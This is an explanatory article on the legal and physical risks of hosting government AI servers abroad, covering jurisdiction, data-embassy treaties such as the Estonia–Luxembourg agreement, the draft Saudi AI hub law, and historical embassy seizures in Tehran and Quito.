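# AI servers hosted in another country: legal jurisdiction, physical control and the risk of access by insiders and the host state

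## Who has authority over a server abroad, and who can reach it

Governments and companies often run their AI systems, and keep the data behind them, on servers in another country. Some want a copy that would survive a war, a fire or an earthquake at home. Others cannot realistically build what they need at home. AI data centres take so much capital, electricity and specialised hardware that most countries cannot fund or sustain enough of them to meet their own demand, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026), a policy paper for governments considering such arrangements. Hosting abroad eases that shortage, but it puts the machines under foreign law and within physical reach of foreign police and of technicians whom the data's owner did not hire.

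### The parties and the layers

The state that places its systems abroad is the guest state, and the state that receives them is the host state. A company, the operator, usually runs the data centre or the cloud service in it. The operator's home state, where it is incorporated or has its headquarters, may be a third country. Anyone who rents space or machines from the operator is a tenant. A guest state is often one of several tenants with their own servers in the same building, which the industry calls colocation. A few guest states have negotiated treaties that give their server space abroad protections like those of an embassy. The space is called a data embassy if it holds backups, or a digital embassy if it also runs live services or AI. Most hosting abroad is not covered by such a treaty.

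Different people control different layers of an AI data centre. The lowest layer is the land and the building, with its fence, guards and doors, and the next is power and cooling. AI chips draw a great deal of electricity and turn it into heat, so a hall full of them constantly needs power from the local grid or from fuelled generators, and cooling from chillers and pumps. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) treats these physical demands as the main limit on a country's control over its AI. Unlike software, which crosses borders easily, computing capacity can only go where there is power, cooling and a fast enough connection.

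The network connection is another layer of access. Fibre-optic cables enter the building and end in a meet-me room, where telecommunications companies link their equipment and exchange traffic. In *Data centre security for users further information* (2022), Britain's National Protective Security Authority, the government's adviser on physical security, identifies these rooms as a higher risk and recommends strict control over who enters.

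The servers and chips are in the data hall. A tenant who rents a whole hall usually has to secure it, which adds a second perimeter inside the operator's. In a shared hall, people unknown to the tenant may have access to the same room, according to *The data hall* by CPNI, the NPSA's predecessor.

The next layer, software administration, consists of the accounts engineers use to start, stop, update and inspect the machines, which they can do from outside the building. Some companies split this work across time zones so that someone is always in office hours, and NPSA's *Geography and ownership risks for users* (2022) warns that the law of each place engineers log in from also applies. The last layer is the cryptographic keys, the secret numbers that make encrypted data readable again. They can be stored in the same rack as the disks they unlock, or in a ministry on another continent.

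### Making a rule and enforcing it

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to set and enforce rules. *Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2014) distinguishes three forms: prescriptive jurisdiction is the authority to make law, adjudicatory jurisdiction is the authority of courts to decide cases, and enforcement jurisdiction is the authority to compel people, for example by search, seizure or arrest. Servers abroad pose a problem because a state's authority to make law extends further than its authority to enforce it. A parliament may pass a law about a server in another country, but its police may not go there and unplug the machine unless that country agrees.

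The standard case on a state's authority beyond its borders is the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish vessel on the high seas, killing eight Turkish sailors and passengers. Turkey prosecuted a French officer, and France objected that Turkey had no authority over him. The Permanent Court of International Justice, then the world's court for disputes between states, sided with Turkey in 1927. It held that a state may apply its law to events outside its borders unless a rule forbids it, but may exercise its power on another state's territory only if a rule permits it. Turkey was able to arrest the officer because he was in Constantinople, where the *Lotus* had sailed after the collision.

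How far a state may legislate about events abroad has remained in dispute since then. Ryngaert describes a process of claim and protest, in which a state's claim can lose its legal validity if enough other states object strongly and on legal grounds. The rule against a state acting on foreign soil is much firmer.

The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, in the Council of the European Union's text of 2025, applies the same distinction to computers. Article 28 obliges each party to let its authorities search computer systems and seize data in its own territory. Article 27 covers orders to a person in the state's territory to hand over data in that person's "possession or control", and sets no condition on where the data are. A state that cannot search a server abroad may therefore still be able to order someone in its own territory to hand over the data on it. Article 5 adds that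 the convention does not entitle a state to perform, on another state's territory, functions that the other state reserves for its own authorities.

These rules cover criminal investigations and do not yet bind anyone as treaty law. The convention needs 40 parties to enter into force, according to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime. In July 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* page listed three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. It also listed more than 70 signatories, including China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom but not the United States. The text is therefore fair evidence of which powers governments regard as normal.

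A state needs a ground for claiming jurisdiction, and two grounds matter most for data centres. Territorial jurisdiction covers what anyone does within the state's borders, and nationality jurisdiction covers what its own citizens and companies do anywhere. The cybercrime convention requires its parties to claim territorial jurisdiction over the crimes it lists, but only allows them to claim nationality jurisdiction.

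NPSA cites Russia as an example of state power over data stored within a country, and China as an example of power that may extend beyond it. Russia's domestic intelligence agency, the FSB, can compel companies and individuals to share data stored in Russia, and could stop them from telling the data's owner. China's National Intelligence Law allows Chinese agencies to demand help from Chinese organisations and individuals, which may affect a customer's control over its information even if the data are outside mainland China. The US CLOUD Act also covers data that American providers keep abroad.

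Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, call an operator's nationality a "jurisdictional hook", a legal basis for a government to claim authority over a facility that would otherwise lie outside it. They distinguish this claim from control. Several governments may claim the same data centre at once, but their ability to get data out of it or restrict the use of its chips depends on their enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements. The host state is in the stronger position because it can send officers to the site, while the operator's home state has to work through the company, which it can fine or prosecute at headquarters.

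### What an AI server holds, and three kinds of harm

The most familiar assets at risk are stored records, such as registers, case files, backups and logs. An AI service adds prompts, which users type in, and outputs, which the model returns. The prompts can be more revealing than the records, because people may tell a government chatbot about illnesses, debts and separations that appear in no official file. The server also holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines, and even a very large model's weights fit on a few ordinary disk drives. Computing capacity can't be copied, but someone can use it for another purpose, remove the chips or switch them off.

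These assets can be harmed in three ways. Disclosure means that someone reads or copies what the owner meant to keep secret. Tampering means that someone alters the data, the model or the software around it. Denial of service means that the owner can no longer use the system. Security engineers often use the phrase only for floods of junk traffic, but here it covers any cause, including a power cut or a court order. *Data Storage, Access and Control* (2025), from Australia's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, discusses foreign control of data centres under the corresponding headings of data confidentiality, integrity and availability.

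Disclosure, tampering and denial are best considered separately because a protection against one may do nothing about another. Encryption, for example, does not help a ministry when the electricity is off. Copying leaves the original in place, so disclosure can go unnoticed, and no one can reverse it. CISC warns that a government may compel a foreign-owned or foreign-operated facility to hand over a client's data without the client's knowledge. Tampering may be just as hard to notice. If someone changed a benefits model so that it gave one group of applicants slightly worse advice, the service would keep running and officials might take months to notice. Denial is obvious within minutes, and a working copy elsewhere can repair much of the damage.

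### An example with three states

Suppose that state A has trained a model on its own case files to answer citizens' questions about taxes and benefits and to draft replies for its officials. A cannot get enough chips at home, so it puts its servers in a locked part of a data hall in state B, where a company from state C runs the building. The company's technicians in B replace failed parts, and its engineers in C administer the systems remotely. A is the guest state, B the host state and C the operator's home state. No treaty covers the arrangement.

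| Layer | Who has legal authority | Who can physically reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building | B, by territory; C over the company | The company's guards and staff; B's police and army |
| Power and cooling | B, which regulates the grid | Utility workers in B; the company's technicians |
| Network | B, which regulates the carriers | Carriers' staff; the company's staff; B's authorities |
| Servers and chips | B, by territory; A as owner; C over the company | The company's technicians; A's staff when on site; B's police if they enter |
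| Software administration | B and C, over engineers on their soil; C over the company; A by contract | Engineers at their own desks, mostly in C |
| Keys | The state where the keys are, and the state whose law binds their holder | Only A's officials if the keys stay in A; otherwise whoever keeps them in B or C |

A treaty between A and B could change much of the middle column. For instance, B might promise that its police will not enter A's part of the hall. The right-hand column would stay the same, because the same people would still have physical access to the machines. A can change that column only by moving the keys, the administrators, or a second copy of the whole service.

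The layers also differ in the harm they make possible. Someone who controls only the power supply can stop the model but cannot read prompts. Someone who controls the network can also interrupt the service, and can record the traffic, though encryption may hide its content. Access to the servers themselves makes all three harms possible, as does a sufficiently privileged administrator's account, which its holder can use from another country. Someone with an encrypted copy of the data can read it if they also have the keys.

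The Tony Blair Institute therefore advises guest states to decide in advance which functions they will never delegate to a host or provider, including cryptographic controls and access management. It also advises them to examine the subcontractors, support arrangements, telecom links and software-update channels the service depends on. Any of these could bring a fourth or fifth state into the example.

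### How often the operator is foreign

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how much of the world's computing capacity is in the same position as the building in state B. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they asked the AI search tool Perplexity a standard question about "sovereign compute projects" in each of 193 countries, and used Google and industry databases where that gave no clear result. They built the dataset from news articles, government announcements and industry reports, reviewing everything in it by hand and copying nothing from Perplexity's summaries. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, all outside the United States, with a total investment of about $360 billion.

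For each project, the researchers looked for the operator, which they defined as a company that either ran the data centre or provided cloud services there. The number of chips is public for few projects, so they used investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity.

American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American shares were 27% and 56%. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects, with 5% of the value, and operators from the host country ran 10%, with 11% of the value. The researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of projects, which accounted for 36% of the value.

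Because of that last figure, the American companies' share of the value could be anywhere from 48%, if they run none of the unattributed projects, to 84%, if they run all of them. The paper's headline figure for foreign operators of any nationality, 53% of the value, looks a little too high. It appears to count the full Chinese 5% as foreign, but a table in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), the earlier version of the study with its appendices, puts Chinese firms outside China at only 1%. Without the Chinese firms that operate at home, the foreign share is about 49%.

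Richardson and colleagues use the same data to estimate that the US government could claim some authority over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. They add the 54% on American soil, a figure from the market-research firm Synergy Research Group, to the 48% of the remainder that is American-operated: 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48). These two shares involve different kinds of authority. The United States is the host state for the 54% and can send in its own officers, but for the other 22% it is the operator's home state and has to rely on the company, while the local officers belong to another government.

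The researchers call the estimates rough. Public sources cover China poorly, and some governments deliberately underreport their computing projects. A dollar also buys different amounts of computing in different places, since construction wages vary and large buyers get discounts. The data stop in the third quarter of 2024, so they predate two years of very heavy spending on AI data centres. The definition of an operator also covers both the company that runs the building and the company that runs the cloud service. These are often different firms from different countries, so A would have to ask about the staff and home state of both.

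## What treaties and host-country laws promise

### The embassy rules of 1961

Data embassies are modelled on ordinary embassies, whose legal protections are set out in the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961), which nearly all states accept. The convention calls the guest state the sending state and the host state the receiving state. It protects the diplomatic mission, meaning the ambassador's whole establishment in the host country, and four of its articles matter for data.

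Article 22 makes the mission's premises inviolable, which means the host's officials may not enter without the consent of the head of the mission. The article contains no exception for fire. The host also has a "special duty" to protect the premises against intrusion and damage. The premises and the property on them are immune from search, requisition (the state taking property for its own use), and attachment and execution (courts freezing and seizing property). A server that an embassy keeps on its premises for its own work therefore has about as much legal protection as a machine abroad can have.

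Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes a mission's archives and documents inviolable at any time, "wherever they may be". This looks more useful for a data centre than protection tied to a building, because it also applies to files held elsewhere. However, it covers only the mission's archives and documents, and the convention does not define "archives". An embassy's own correspondence on a rented server fits that description fairly well, but a population register or a tax office's case files do not obviously fit it.

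Under Article 27, the host must permit and protect the mission's free communication for official purposes, including messages in code, and may not open or detain the diplomatic bag. But a mission needs the host's consent to install a wireless transmitter. According to the United Nations' introductory note to the treaty, *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, this requirement was probably the most controversial issue at the 1961 conference. Only technologically advanced states operated transmitters then, and others feared propaganda broadcasts from buildings they could not enter. The same rule might apply to a guest state that wants a satellite link on the roof of a data centre to avoid depending on the host's cables.

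Under Article 45, if two states break off relations, the host must still respect and protect the guest's premises, property and archives, even in armed conflict. The guest may entrust them to a third state that the host accepts. Hosts have not always followed these rules.

Under the Vienna Convention, an embassy's land remains the host country's territory, although many people believe it is foreign soil. Article 21 requires the host to help the guest acquire premises "on its territory, in accordance with its laws", and Article 41 requires diplomats to respect the host's laws. A theft inside an embassy is a crime in the host country, although the police need permission to enter and investigate. The host keeps its authority to make law for the premises but gives up most of its authority to enforce that law there. If the protected space is a server hall, the host's building code and electricity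 rules still apply.

### Why a server hall is not plainly an embassy

Article 1 of the Vienna Convention defines the premises of the mission as buildings, or parts of buildings, "used for the purposes of the mission", whoever owns them. A rented room in a data centre can therefore qualify if it is used for those purposes. Article 3 lists a mission's functions as representing the guest state, protecting its interests and its nationals, negotiating, reporting home and promoting friendly relations. The list is open-ended, so a guest state could argue that it includes safeguarding the state's records abroad. It is harder to argue that it includes answering citizens' tax questions back home. Article 41 forbids uses of the premises that are incompatible with the mission's functions. Under Article 12, a mission also needs the host's express consent to open offices outside the locality where it is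 established, and many data centres are far from the capital.

A case about a building in Paris suggests that a guest state could not make its server hall part of its embassy simply by declaring it so. In 2011 French investigators were looking into how Teodoro Nguema Obiang Mangue, a minister in Equatorial Guinea and the president's son, had paid for property in France. They searched 42 avenue Foch on 28 September and took away luxury cars. On 4 October the embassy of Equatorial Guinea told France that it had used the building for its mission for years, and paper signs marking it as embassy premises went up the same day. A week later France refused to recognise the claim. The embassy then described the building as the residence of Equatorial Guinea's delegate to UNESCO, and later as the embassy's own offices, but France refused each time. French investigators searched the building again in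 February 2012, and a judge attached it that July.

In Equatorial Guinea v. France (2020), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether a state could designate a building as its diplomatic premises without the host's agreement. The judges found little help in the definition in Article 1 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, so they turned to the rest of the convention. Under Article 2, states establish diplomatic relations and permanent missions by mutual consent. A host can expel a diplomat it distrusts, but it has no equivalent power over a building. If the sending state could designate premises alone, an unwilling host would have to protect the building or break off relations, and Article 45 would require it to keep protecting the building even after a break. The judges also noted that several countries, including Germany, South Africa and Brazil, already required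 prior approval, apparently without any complaint that this breached the convention.

In *Immunities and Criminal Proceedings (Equatorial Guinea v. France)* (2020), the International Court of Justice held that a building does not become premises of the mission if the host state objects, provided that the objection is timely and neither arbitrary nor discriminatory. The host need not have published a procedure beforehand. The court found that the disputed building had never acquired diplomatic status and that France had not breached the convention.

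The case's reasoning applies easily to servers, although the dispute was not about them. A host state that objects promptly can stop a guest state from turning a rented server hall into embassy premises. The limits on the power to object may help a guest whose host has known about the hall for years without objecting, but they are weak protection for ministry records already stored there. It is safer to get the host's written consent before moving anything in, as Estonia did.

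### The Estonia–Luxembourg agreement

In 2007 cyberattacks took down 58 Estonian websites at once, including those of the government, most newspapers and several banks. Estonia lost no data, but according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*, the attacks did much to advance the idea of keeping a working copy of the state's systems abroad. The two governments signed a treaty on 20 June 2017, and since 2018 an extension of the Estonian government's cloud has run in a LuxConnect data centre.

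The preamble to the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* (2017) places the agreement "in the spirit of" the Vienna Convention but declares the convention "not sufficient" as a legal framework for hosting data. The two governments therefore wrote rules for a data centre instead of calling it an embassy.

Article 3 of Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg makes the premises inviolable. No Luxembourg administrative, judicial, military or police official may enter without prior approval from Estonia's authorised representative. Luxembourg may presume that approval in a fire, or in another emergency that requires immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. Article 31 of the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations similarly lets a host assume consent to enter a consulate in a fire or other disaster that needs prompt protective action. The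 convention on embassies has no such presumption, so Estonia's server hall is protected against entry like a consulate rather than an embassy. The exception is sensible for a room full of electrical equipment, but it allows Luxembourg to enter without Estonia's actual approval. The agreement does not specify who decides that an emergency exists, or require officials to tell Estonia that they entered or to record what they touched.

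Article 4 requires Luxembourg to take appropriate measures against intrusion and damage. Measures are appropriate if they match the protection Luxembourg gives itself, so the level of security Estonia is promised can change as Luxembourg's own does.

Article 5 gives the equipment and licences that Estonia installs immunity from every form of legal process. For example, a company that has won a lawsuit against Estonia could not have a Luxembourg court seize the disks to collect the debt.

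Article 6 addresses the main weakness of the 1961 rules by treating everything Estonia stores in the premises as archives of the Republic of Estonia, including records such as a land register that might not qualify as an embassy's documents. These archives are exempt from search, requisition, attachment and execution. Estonia may use any code and encryption for its official communications, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict the communications of the premises. If events beyond the parties' control interrupt communications, the premises get the same priority as diplomatic missions.

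Article 7 forbids uses of the premises that are incompatible with the purpose of the agreement or with international law. Article 8 places the agreement under international and European Union law, supplemented by the law of Luxembourg, and does not mention Estonian law. A dispute that the two states cannot settle by negotiation goes to three arbitrators. Each side appoints one within two months of a request for arbitration, and those two choose a president who is a national of neither state. If the tribunal is still incomplete after three months, either side may ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make the missing appointments. The tribunal's decisions are final and binding.

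Under Article 10, either state may end the arrangement with 24 months' notice, without giving a reason. Luxembourg may then hand the archives and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify that representative, it must protect the archives as it protects its own and release them only to a legal representative of Estonia. The clause makes most sense as a plan for the occupation of Estonia, when an occupying power might send people to collect the servers. Luxembourg would then have to make a political and legal judgement about who legally represented the Estonian state.

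### What remains in Luxembourg's hands

The Estonia–Luxembourg agreement requires Luxembourg to provide the space and hand it over "in full working condition". The treaty contains no figures for electricity, cooling or permitted downtime. The two governments' technical authorities were to settle the conditions of the lease, so they may have agreed such figures separately. Even so, the machinery outside the hall and most of the people who maintain it are under Luxembourg's control.

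Article 3 restrains only people who exercise public authority. If a technician employed by the data centre company enters without permission, Estonia has to rely on Luxembourg's duty to prevent intrusion. The agreement also grants no personal immunity. A visiting Estonian engineer would have immunity only through diplomatic status obtained some other way, and a local employee of the data centre is protected only by Luxembourg's general law.

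Two of the agreement's definitions cause problems if it is used as a template for AI. It defines the protected equipment as assets that Estonia owns and uses to store data and information systems. A government that runs an AI model abroad will often rent the chips, and the cloud company that owns them could not claim Estonia's immunity under this wording. The chips also run the model, which is not storage. A guest state with a live AI service would want a definition that covered rented processors, model weights, prompts and outputs, and would probably want the purpose clause to mention running the service. Otherwise, a host that disliked what the model was doing could argue that it had agreed only to host records.

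Arbitration is better suited to disagreements about rent or access than to the secret copying of a disk, which Estonia would first have to discover. A tribunal might order compensation or an apology many months later, but it could not make the data secret again. Only Luxembourg and Estonia are parties to the agreement, so if a company from a third country supplied the servers or administered them remotely, the agreement would not bind that company's home government.

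### Monaco and the claim of sovereign territory

Monaco signed its own agreement with Luxembourg on 15 July 2021. The principality covers about two square kilometres, so any second data centre at home would be exposed to the same flood or earthquake as the first. Monaco now keeps a duplicate of its entire government cloud, called a digital twin, at Bissen in Luxembourg. The Luxembourg government cites a recommended distance of 120 kilometres between two storage sites.

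The same government describes both data centres as sovereign territory of the country that owns the data, and says embassies are sovereign territory too. The claim about embassies is wrong under the Vienna Convention. The Estonian treaty does not support the claim about data centres. Luxembourg provides the premises for rent, its law applies where the agreement is silent, and it may end the arrangement by giving notice. A country would be unlikely to accept such a notice clause for its own territory. An official who believes the data centre is on Estonian soil may not think to check who controls the generators.

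### Host-country statutes: Bahrain and the Saudi draft

A host country can also offer protection through its own legislation, without a treaty with each guest country. Bahrain's Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018, on cloud services for foreign parties, places the data that foreign customers keep in Bahraini data centres under the law and courts of the customer's own country. The decree addresses the commercial concern that storing records in Bahrain would subject a company to two sets of data laws at once, and it does not give the data centre diplomatic status.

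Saudi Arabia has a more ambitious proposal, the draft Global AI Hub Law, which its telecommunications regulator published on 14 April 2025 and opened for comment until 14 May. Despite its title, the draft is mainly about data centres, or physically isolated and clearly marked parts of them, which it calls hubs. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes three types of hub.

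A private hub is for the sole use of a foreign government, the "guest country", which must first sign a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia. The guest country's law governs the hub. According to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, the guest country would receive appropriate immunities and privileges for staff, premises, communications, data and technology, and the bilateral agreement would set the details. The draft goes further than the Estonian treaty in at least two ways, by covering staff and by applying the guest country's law to the hub.

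An extended hub belongs to an operator, typically a company, that hosts for itself or its subscribers under the guest country's law. The hub also needs a bilateral agreement, and the guest country has to guarantee that the operator will comply with the relevant laws and international best practice. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the wording on privileges unclear. The draft implies that an extended hub could have the same immunities as a private one, or similar ones, but does not grant them explicitly. An AI company considering this option would want its immunities stated in the bilateral agreement, which its own government would have to negotiate.

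Under the Saudi draft, a Saudi-incorporated provider would run a virtual hub for customers abroad, without needing a bilateral agreement. Saudi Arabia would approve a list of designated foreign states, and a customer's content would fall under the law of the designated state where that customer is domiciled or incorporated. Courts there could issue binding orders to produce, disclose or preserve the content, and Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders (O'Connell 2025, *KSA*). This resembles the Bahraini model. A customer's home government might gain more from the Saudi draft than the customer does, because its courts could demand the data that its laws protect.

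### How the Saudi government could step in

The draft would still give Saudi authorities several means of access. They could send officials into a private hub only for critical threats, and O'Connell gives fire and national emergency as examples. Because a government usually decides for itself what counts as a national emergency, this exception is much wider than the one in the Estonian treaty, which requires a need for immediate protective measures and a danger to safety.

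In a virtual hub, Saudi Arabia could act under its own law or international law if its authorities had reasonable grounds to think that hosting or processing a customer's content might harm the kingdom or another country, or interfere in another country's domestic affairs. Pinsent Masons quotes the test as "reasonably considers", a low bar because officials would not have to prove harm first. The test might cover a newspaper's archive or an AI model that answers questions about Gulf politics.

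The Council of Ministers, or someone it delegates, could also terminate any agreement or approval to protect "the Kingdom's safety, national security, and sovereignty" (quoted in Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*), or if diplomatic relations with the guest country ended. Law firms differ slightly on how long the protections would then last. Pinsent Masons describe a general period of 120 days, or longer if the termination notice allows it, while customers move out. Al Tamimi & Company (2025), a Middle Eastern law firm, apply the 120 days to virtual hubs and report that private and extended hubs would keep their privileges for the period set in the bilateral agreement. Reed Smith also says the period depends on the type of hub, so Al Tamimi's account is probably the better reading.

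The 120 days may be enough for a company with a few backups, but almost certainly not for a ministry that has to find several thousand AI chips, and the power to run them, in another country. The Vienna Convention also gives the guest much stronger protection if diplomatic relations are broken off. Article 45 requires the host to go on protecting the premises and archives, with no end date, whereas the Saudi draft makes a break in relations a ground for ending the arrangement.

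Under a closing provision, nothing in the law may prejudice Saudi Arabia's safety, national security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty. A guest state could fairly object that it would need the law's protection precisely when those interests are at stake.

None of this is law yet, as far as public sources show. The May 2026 version of CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes the draft as not enacted, and no report of its adoption had appeared by early October. The final text may differ, and a guest with enough bargaining power could close many of the gaps through a bilateral agreement.

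### Treaty, statute and contract

A host state can withdraw a promise made in a statute more easily than one made in a treaty. A treaty binds the host state to the guest state, and neither can amend it alone. Under the general law of treaties, a state may not use its own legislation to justify breaking one. The authorities that passed a statute can repeal it or add an exception, and a foreign customer would have little standing to complain.

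The Saudi private hub would combine a treaty with domestic law. If the treaty required two years' notice of termination and the Council of Ministers used its statutory power to terminate sooner, Saudi Arabia would breach the treaty, but local officials and courts might still follow the statute. A careful guest state would therefore ask for a clause in both the treaty and Saudi law giving the treaty priority.

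An ordinary cloud contract gives no immunity. The provider can promise to encrypt the data, to warn the customer about official demands and to contest them in court where the law allows, but it can't make promises on behalf of the police. In the earlier example, officers of state B with a valid warrant could enter the hall and remove A's servers as they could any company's. General international law gives state property some protection from foreign courts, but this mainly concerns lawsuits and creditors, and it helps little if the machines belong to the cloud company.

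| Arrangement | When host officials may enter | Governing law | How the host can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embassy, Vienna Convention | With the consent of the head of mission | International law; host law also applies | By breaking off relations, after which it must still protect premises and archives |
| Estonia–Luxembourg agreement | With Estonia's approval, presumed in a fire or other emergency | International and EU law, then Luxembourg's | 24 months' notice |
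| Saudi private hub (draft) | In a fire or national emergency | Guest country's law | Decision of the Council of Ministers; privileges last as long as the bilateral agreement provides |
| Saudi virtual hub (draft) | No diplomatic protection against entry | Law of the customer's designated home state, for content | Decision of the Council of Ministers; 120 days to move out |
| Ordinary cloud contract | Whenever host law allows | The law chosen in the contract, and host law | No host promise to end |

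### Is the embassy a good model?

Supporters of data embassies can point out that the realistic alternative is often worse. The Tony Blair Institute argues that most countries cannot build enough AI capacity at home. If so, many governments will put sensitive systems abroad anyway, and a treaty that bars the police from the data hall is better than a contract that does not. Such a treaty also gives officials a clear rule. A Luxembourg investigator who wants Estonian data doesn't have to interpret the scope of Article 24, because the agreement requires him to stay out and ask Estonia. Luxembourg also has a reason to comply, since a single search would deter other governments that might have placed their data there.

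The attraction for companies is mostly regulatory. Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, thinks a Saudi hub where the EU's data protection and AI rules applied directly could help European and Saudi businesses work together. CMS expects less friction for firms that must satisfy several countries' rules on where data may go, and faster service for users in the Middle East. These may be real benefits, but they concern which rules a company has to follow and would exist even if the host state could enter the building freely.

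The first objection is to the comparison with an embassy. An embassy has an ambassador, guards and diplomats who would notice a police officer at the door. A server hall is usually empty, and the people who enter it most often work for the operator. A treaty can copy the rule that protects an embassy from entry, but there may be no one in the hall to refuse consent or to notice that the police never asked for it.

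Reciprocity also protects hosted servers less than it protects embassies. According to the United Nations note, states have symmetrical interests in diplomatic law, with communications the main exception. Nearly every government has embassies abroad and hosts foreign ones at home, so a government that searches an embassy puts its own diplomats at risk. Article 47 of the Vienna Convention allows a host to apply a rule restrictively to another state's mission if that state does the same to the host's mission. Under the 2017 agreement, Luxembourg hosts Estonia's servers, but Estonia hosts none for Luxembourg. If Luxembourg broke the agreement, Estonia could protest, go to arbitration or move its data elsewhere, but it could not retaliate in kind. Luxembourg's concern for its reputation therefore has to provide most of the deterrence that mutual exposure provides for embassies. This probably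 makes Luxembourg, a small state that markets itself as a safe host, a better prospect than a large power with many other interests at stake.

The label has also spread to arrangements that offer much less. CMS calls all three Saudi hubs "data embassies", but its own table lists no diplomatic privileges for virtual hubs. A hospital group that rented space in a virtual hub would get a choice of law, 120 days' notice and a host with a broad right to intervene. That may be a good deal, but it has little in common with an embassy, and buyers who rely on the label may pay for protection they haven't been promised.

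## When physical control defeated legal protection

No public report describes a host state entering a data embassy. This is only weak evidence that data embassies are safe, because the few that exist are recent and Luxembourg is on good terms with both countries that have one there. Embassies and state papers have a much longer history, and in several cases whoever controlled the building overrode the law. The owners' chances of recovering what they lost depended largely on whether it was a building or secret information.

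### The US embassy in Tehran

In October 1979 the United States told Iran that it would admit the deposed Shah for medical treatment, and asked whether its embassy in Tehran would be safe. The Vienna Convention obliged Iran to protect the building and its archives, and the foreign minister promised on two successive days that it would. On 1 November about 5,000 demonstrators gathered outside, and Iranian security forces kept them out.

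Three days later several hundred armed militants overran the compound. The International Court of Justice (ICJ, 1980) later found that the guards made no apparent effort to stop them. The attackers needed more than two hours to break into the upper floor of the main building and another hour to take the vault. Throughout, American diplomats asked the foreign ministry and the prime minister's office for help, but none arrived in time.

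The staff destroyed some of the embassy's files during the attack, and the militants ransacked the rest. An Iranian account, oral-history.ir's *Documentary Pathology of the US Embassy Documents*, puts the total at about 11,000 documents. In 1982 The Harvard Crimson's *Iranian Documents*, citing the Associated Press, reported that bookshops in Tehran were selling a 12-volume edition and that the FBI had taken copies from travellers entering the United States.

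The books kept spreading despite confiscation. By 1986 the series had reached 53 volumes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Purported U.S. Secrets on Sale*. A Los Angeles bookshop was selling spare copies for about $7 each, and the Library of Congress owned a full set. Some pages had clearly been shredded and pieced back together. The volumes included what looked like instructions for using a false Belgian passport, and purported records of American efforts to cultivate sources among Iran's clergy.

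The United States took Iran to the International Court of Justice on 29 November 1979. On 15 December the judges ordered Iran to return the US embassy and release the hostages, and Iran's foreign minister publicly rejected the order the next day. In their final judgment in May 1980, the judges found no proof that the Iranian state had sent the militants who seized the embassy. They therefore did not treat the initial attack as Iran's own act, but they found that Iran had broken its duty to prevent it. Once Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, and other authorities had endorsed the occupation, the militants became agents of the state and Iran was responsible for the occupation.

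That reasoning could matter for a data hall, where the first intruder may be a technician or a private guard. The host state would be responsible for failing to protect the hall. If it also approved of the intrusion and kept what the intruder took, it would probably become responsible for the intrusion too.

The ICJ also found that Iran had been able to protect the embassy. Revolutionary Guards had quickly ended an earlier attack on it in February 1979, and when militants occupied an Iraqi consulate two days after the November seizure, they left on Khomeini's instructions.

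The judges unanimously ordered Iran to hand the building and the archives to a third state acting for the United States. Iran did not comply, and the embassy building is now a museum. Iran held 52 Americans for 444 days, according to The Iran Primer, a reference site on Iranian politics. It released them in January 1981 under a deal brokered by Algeria that also freed Iranian money frozen in the United States.

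Iran did not appear in court, but it complained in letters about decades of American interference, and Khomeini called the embassy a centre of espionage. The judges answered that even proven spying would not have justified the seizure. A host state that suspects diplomats of abusing their position can expel them or break off relations, but Iran had done neither.

### The Mexican embassy in Quito

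Ecuador made a similar complaint about the Mexican embassy in its capital. Jorge Glas, a former vice-president with two convictions for corruption, had been living there since December 2023 and faced new charges. On 5 April 2024 Ecuador seized him in an armed raid, according to Reuters' *Mexico tells World Court Ecuador embassy raid was illegal* (2024). Ecuador's representative later told the ICJ that Mexico had misused its premises for months to shelter "a common criminal", as Mexico News Daily's *Mexico and Ecuador face off at the International Court of Justice* reported. The 1980 judgment makes this a difficult defence, since Ecuador could have broken off relations and closed the embassy, although doing so would not have put Glas in prison.

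Ecuador's raid on the Mexican embassy drew global outrage, according to Van den Berg's *Mexico takes Ecuador to World Court over embassy raid* (2024), and Mexico broke off relations and sued within a week. On 9 April Ecuador confirmed in writing that it would respect and protect the embassy's premises, property and archives. Mexico still asked the ICJ for emergency measures. In May the judges unanimously refused because they saw no urgency, according to JURIST's *ICJ rejects Mexico’s request for preventive measures against Ecuador to protect embassy* (2024). They relied on as many as three assurances from Ecuador and treated such public promises as legally binding, according to the business magazine AméricaEconomía.

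Ecuador filed its own suit on 29 April 2024, accusing Mexico of interfering in the proceedings against Glas. The court gave Mexico until 22 April 2025 and Ecuador until 22 January 2026 to submit written arguments. No report of a judgment on the raid had appeared by early October 2026.

Published accounts of the raid concern Glas rather than Mexico's papers. But the police who removed him from the embassy could also have removed a disk, and a promise made four days later could protect only what was still inside.

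### Timor-Leste's legal papers in Canberra

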